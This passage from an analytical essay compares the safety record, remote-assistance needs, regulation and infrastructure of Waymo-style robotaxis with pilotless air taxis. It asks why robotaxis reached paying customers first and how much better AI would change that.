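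Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Human drivers had 900,509 in about 222 billion miles, also excluding freeways. With distances in millions of miles, the ratio of the two rates is

$$\frac{64/50}{900{,}509/222{,}000} \approx 0.32,$$

so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.25 to 0.40.

The advantage varied by type of crash:

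| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Ratio to human rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| Side or angled impact | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

Waymo's cars very rarely ran into the vehicle in front. Crashes with pedestrians and cyclists were too few to support a conclusion either way.

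Waymo's own analysis covers more than five times the distance. Waymo reports seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected from human drivers, and nine that injured cyclists, compared with about 65. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% rarer, with about three compared with 58. Waymo has an interest in these results, but it uses public crash reports and releases the data needed to repeat the calculation. It also adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

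Both analyses leave out freeways, where stopping is more dangerous. They also compare Waymo with the average of all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so a sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat. Empty cars lower the injury figures in both analyses, because nobody inside can be hurt. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 crashed cars had no occupants. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag goes off have fallen by a similar share, and those do not depend on whether anyone is inside.

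The results do not extend to other companies, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. Ifeng's *Robin Li: autonomous driving is about 10 times as safe as human drivers* (2026) reports a claim that Li, Baidu's chief executive, made at a business summit in November. He said robotaxis have a safety record about ten times as good as human drivers', but gave no data to check this against.

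Nobody can yet compare deaths reliably. The human drivers that Teoh and colleagues studied were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or an average of 1.1 per 50 million miles. Waymo had none in 50 million miles, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time. Waymo says that even its larger mileage is too small to compare deaths alone.

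Counting deaths also raises the question of blame. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A count of all fatal crashes involving a Waymo would include this one.

### A car can stop and ask for help

When a driverless car's software cannot interpret a scene, the car can usually stop until a person helps. Hubbard counts 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California in the third quarter, or about four for every 100 rides. The imaginary aircraft described earlier would use about 9% of its battery if it had to hover for two minutes while waiting for help. Acubed's *Why Direct to Autonomy*, an essay from the Airbus unit that built the experimental Vahana air taxi, also identifies brakes as a fallback that aircraft lack.

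A stopped driverless car can still cause trouble for other road users. In late March 2026, many Apollo Go cars in Wuhan stopped abnormally, and the service suspended paid rides across the city. According to Huxiu, some areas reopened after months of corrections, and in November the company was still running road tests in one district to prepare for a phased return. San Francisco's fire department recorded dozens of cases of driverless cars obstructing its crews in 2023. In Teoh and colleagues' data, the Waymo car was stationary in 28 of 64 crashes.

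A driverless car also has to detect when it should stay stopped. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a woman whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It stopped, then dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over. Cruise halted its driverless service that month.

These failures weaken the claim that stopping is safe, but most of the explanation still holds. When driverless cars block a street, people have time to send help, whereas a fleet of air taxis that lost its software in flight would need hundreds of landing pads within minutes.

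Delivery drones cannot park in mid-air either, yet companies have put them into regular service. A company can accept losing a drone, so this limitation matters most for aircraft that carry people or are heavy enough to kill someone below.

### Practice on public roads

Car companies could test their software in ordinary traffic for years, with a safety driver ready to take the wheel. Waymo had driven 20 million miles on public roads by January 2020, mostly with such drivers. The three US demonstrations of autonomous aircraft in 2026 probably totaled less than 100 hours.

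Driverless cars also need less evidence because they are compared with human drivers, a standard they can beat. Waymo puts the human rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death at 0.21 per million miles. By the earlier rule for failure-free tests, a fleet would need to drive about 14 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that it does better. Waymo's fleet drives that far in less than four weeks. Under the same rule, an aircraft would need about 3 billion failure-free flight hours to show that it meets the one-in-a-billion target.

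Safety drivers do not always prevent crashes. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona when its safety driver failed to intervene. Acubed argues that boredom would be worse in the air, where hazards are rarer, so developers should skip the safety pilot and begin with short, fixed routes that software can handle alone. Airbus flew Vahana for the last time in November 2019, before it had carried any passengers.

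EHang also skipped a long period of testing with pilots on board and did win a certificate, so such testing is not essential for approval of a simple aircraft on a simple route. It matters more for a service like Waymo's, which goes wherever passengers ask.

### Permission before or after

US car makers largely certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and regulators can investigate and demand a recall afterwards. Waymo started with ordinary car models that already met those standards and added its own sensors and software. An aircraft maker, by contrast, must satisfy the FAA before it can sell an ordinary passenger service.

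The recall of nearly 4,000 Waymo robotaxis in June 2026 illustrates the difference. Miller (2026) reports in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. The fault came to light in public service, whereas an aviation regulator would expect the manufacturer to find an equivalent fault before any passenger boarded.

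Self-certification cannot be the whole explanation, because China requires government approval of car models before sale and robotaxis came early there too. China certified a pilotless aircraft in 2023, which removed the obstacle that US developers still face, but public ticket sales did not follow. For both cars and aircraft, permission to operate mattered more than approval of the design.

Car companies also need permission to operate in many places. California approved Waymo's expansion into Sacramento and San Diego only in August 2026. Huxiu reports that after the Wuhan stoppage, Chinese regulators told all robotaxi companies to inspect themselves, and several slowed their expansion. EHang's chief executive described a similar reaction to another company's aircraft accident. But the robotaxi companies already had paying customers and years of data when regulators became cautious.

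### What minor crashes teach

Most robotaxi crashes do little harm, so a company can study many of them for each serious one. Waymo's data contain about 183 crashes with any reported injury and about three with a serious injury or a death. In 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mile an hour. In California alone, Waymo reported 201 collisions in the third quarter, and each produced full sensor recordings.

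We can learn less about the software's mistakes from these collisions than their number suggests, because Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was the striking vehicle in only 11 of the 64 crashes, and definitely or possibly the main contributor in ten. Pilots and controllers also report errors that harmed nobody, which gives aviation a good substitute for the lessons of minor crashes. These reports help only if someone uses them, as the helicopter routes near Reagan National show.

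Uber and Cruise each lost public confidence after one serious crash, and both gave up developing robotaxis. Waymo avoided such a crash for long enough to learn from minor ones. An air taxi company would have fewer minor accidents to learn from and would risk a fatal one much earlier in its growth.

### Roads were already there

A robotaxi company needs depots, chargers and maps, but it does not have to build streets or places to drop people off. Waymo could therefore extend its service by nearly 250 square miles in a week. An air taxi company must find a site, get local approval and install pads and chargers at each new destination.

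A lack of vertiports can explain why air taxis have not spread, but it does not explain why nobody has sold the first ticket. New York's heliports could have supported a small pilotless service if anyone had been allowed to run one. *Electric air taxis are finally ready for takeoff* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Blade, a helicopter service that Joby bought in 2025, flew as many as 200 flights a day in the city in the summer of 2026 and charged $195 for a trip to Kennedy airport.

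Of the five explanations, the inability to stop probably matters most, because it partly explains two of the others. Aircraft fail dangerously, so regulators demand approval first and minor accidents are rare. The lack of landing sites is a separate problem that would remain even if software never failed.

### Was Thrun's reasoning wrong?

Thrun was probably right that a cruising aircraft has less to recognise than a car. Of Waymo's 64 crashes in the IIHS comparison, 60 involved at least one other vehicle, which suggests that traffic causes most of the difficulty on the road. Acubed makes the same argument as Thrun by comparing a typical street with the sky over San Francisco. EHang's aircraft also completed simple passenger flights with much less of the perception that a robotaxi needs on the road.

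The advantage shrinks near the ground, where temporary changes can make a company's knowledge of a place out of date. Waymo's cars drove into construction sites that their software should have avoided, and Amazon's drones hit a crane that workers had put up that morning.

Thrun's larger mistake was to assume that the easier problem would reach customers first. It can take longer if an incomplete solution is useless. Waymo could open to the public before it had automated every rare event, which Thrun saw as the hard part of driving, because its cars can stop and consult a person. An air taxi has to handle nearly all of its rare events safely from the first paid flight.

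### How much does better AI change?

AI systems have improved greatly since 2025 and could take over more of the judgements that still need a person. Acubed expected people to handle conversations with air traffic control because software could not do it reliably, but that is now a much smaller obstacle. Better AI could also generate more varied emergencies for simulators and help engineers write machine-checked proofs about flight software. Such a proof shows that the code meets its specification, but the specification may still omit hazards such as a crane or an iced-up sensor.

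Waymo's California cars stopped for remote help 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters. At the same rate, an air taxi flying 20-mile trips would need help on about one trip in ten. Even if better software cut the rate by 90%, it would need help on about one trip in 100, and each time it would need a safe way to wait. Aircraft would face different problems from cars, so the real rate could be higher or lower.

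EHang's experience suggests that intelligence is only one of several constraints. The EH216-S follows routes people set in advance, and it received its certificate before any of the recent advances. Smarter onboard software would probably not have ended its operator's wait to sell tickets. Software also cannot add charge to a battery or clear a blocked landing pad, although it could choose sooner and better among the pads still within reach.
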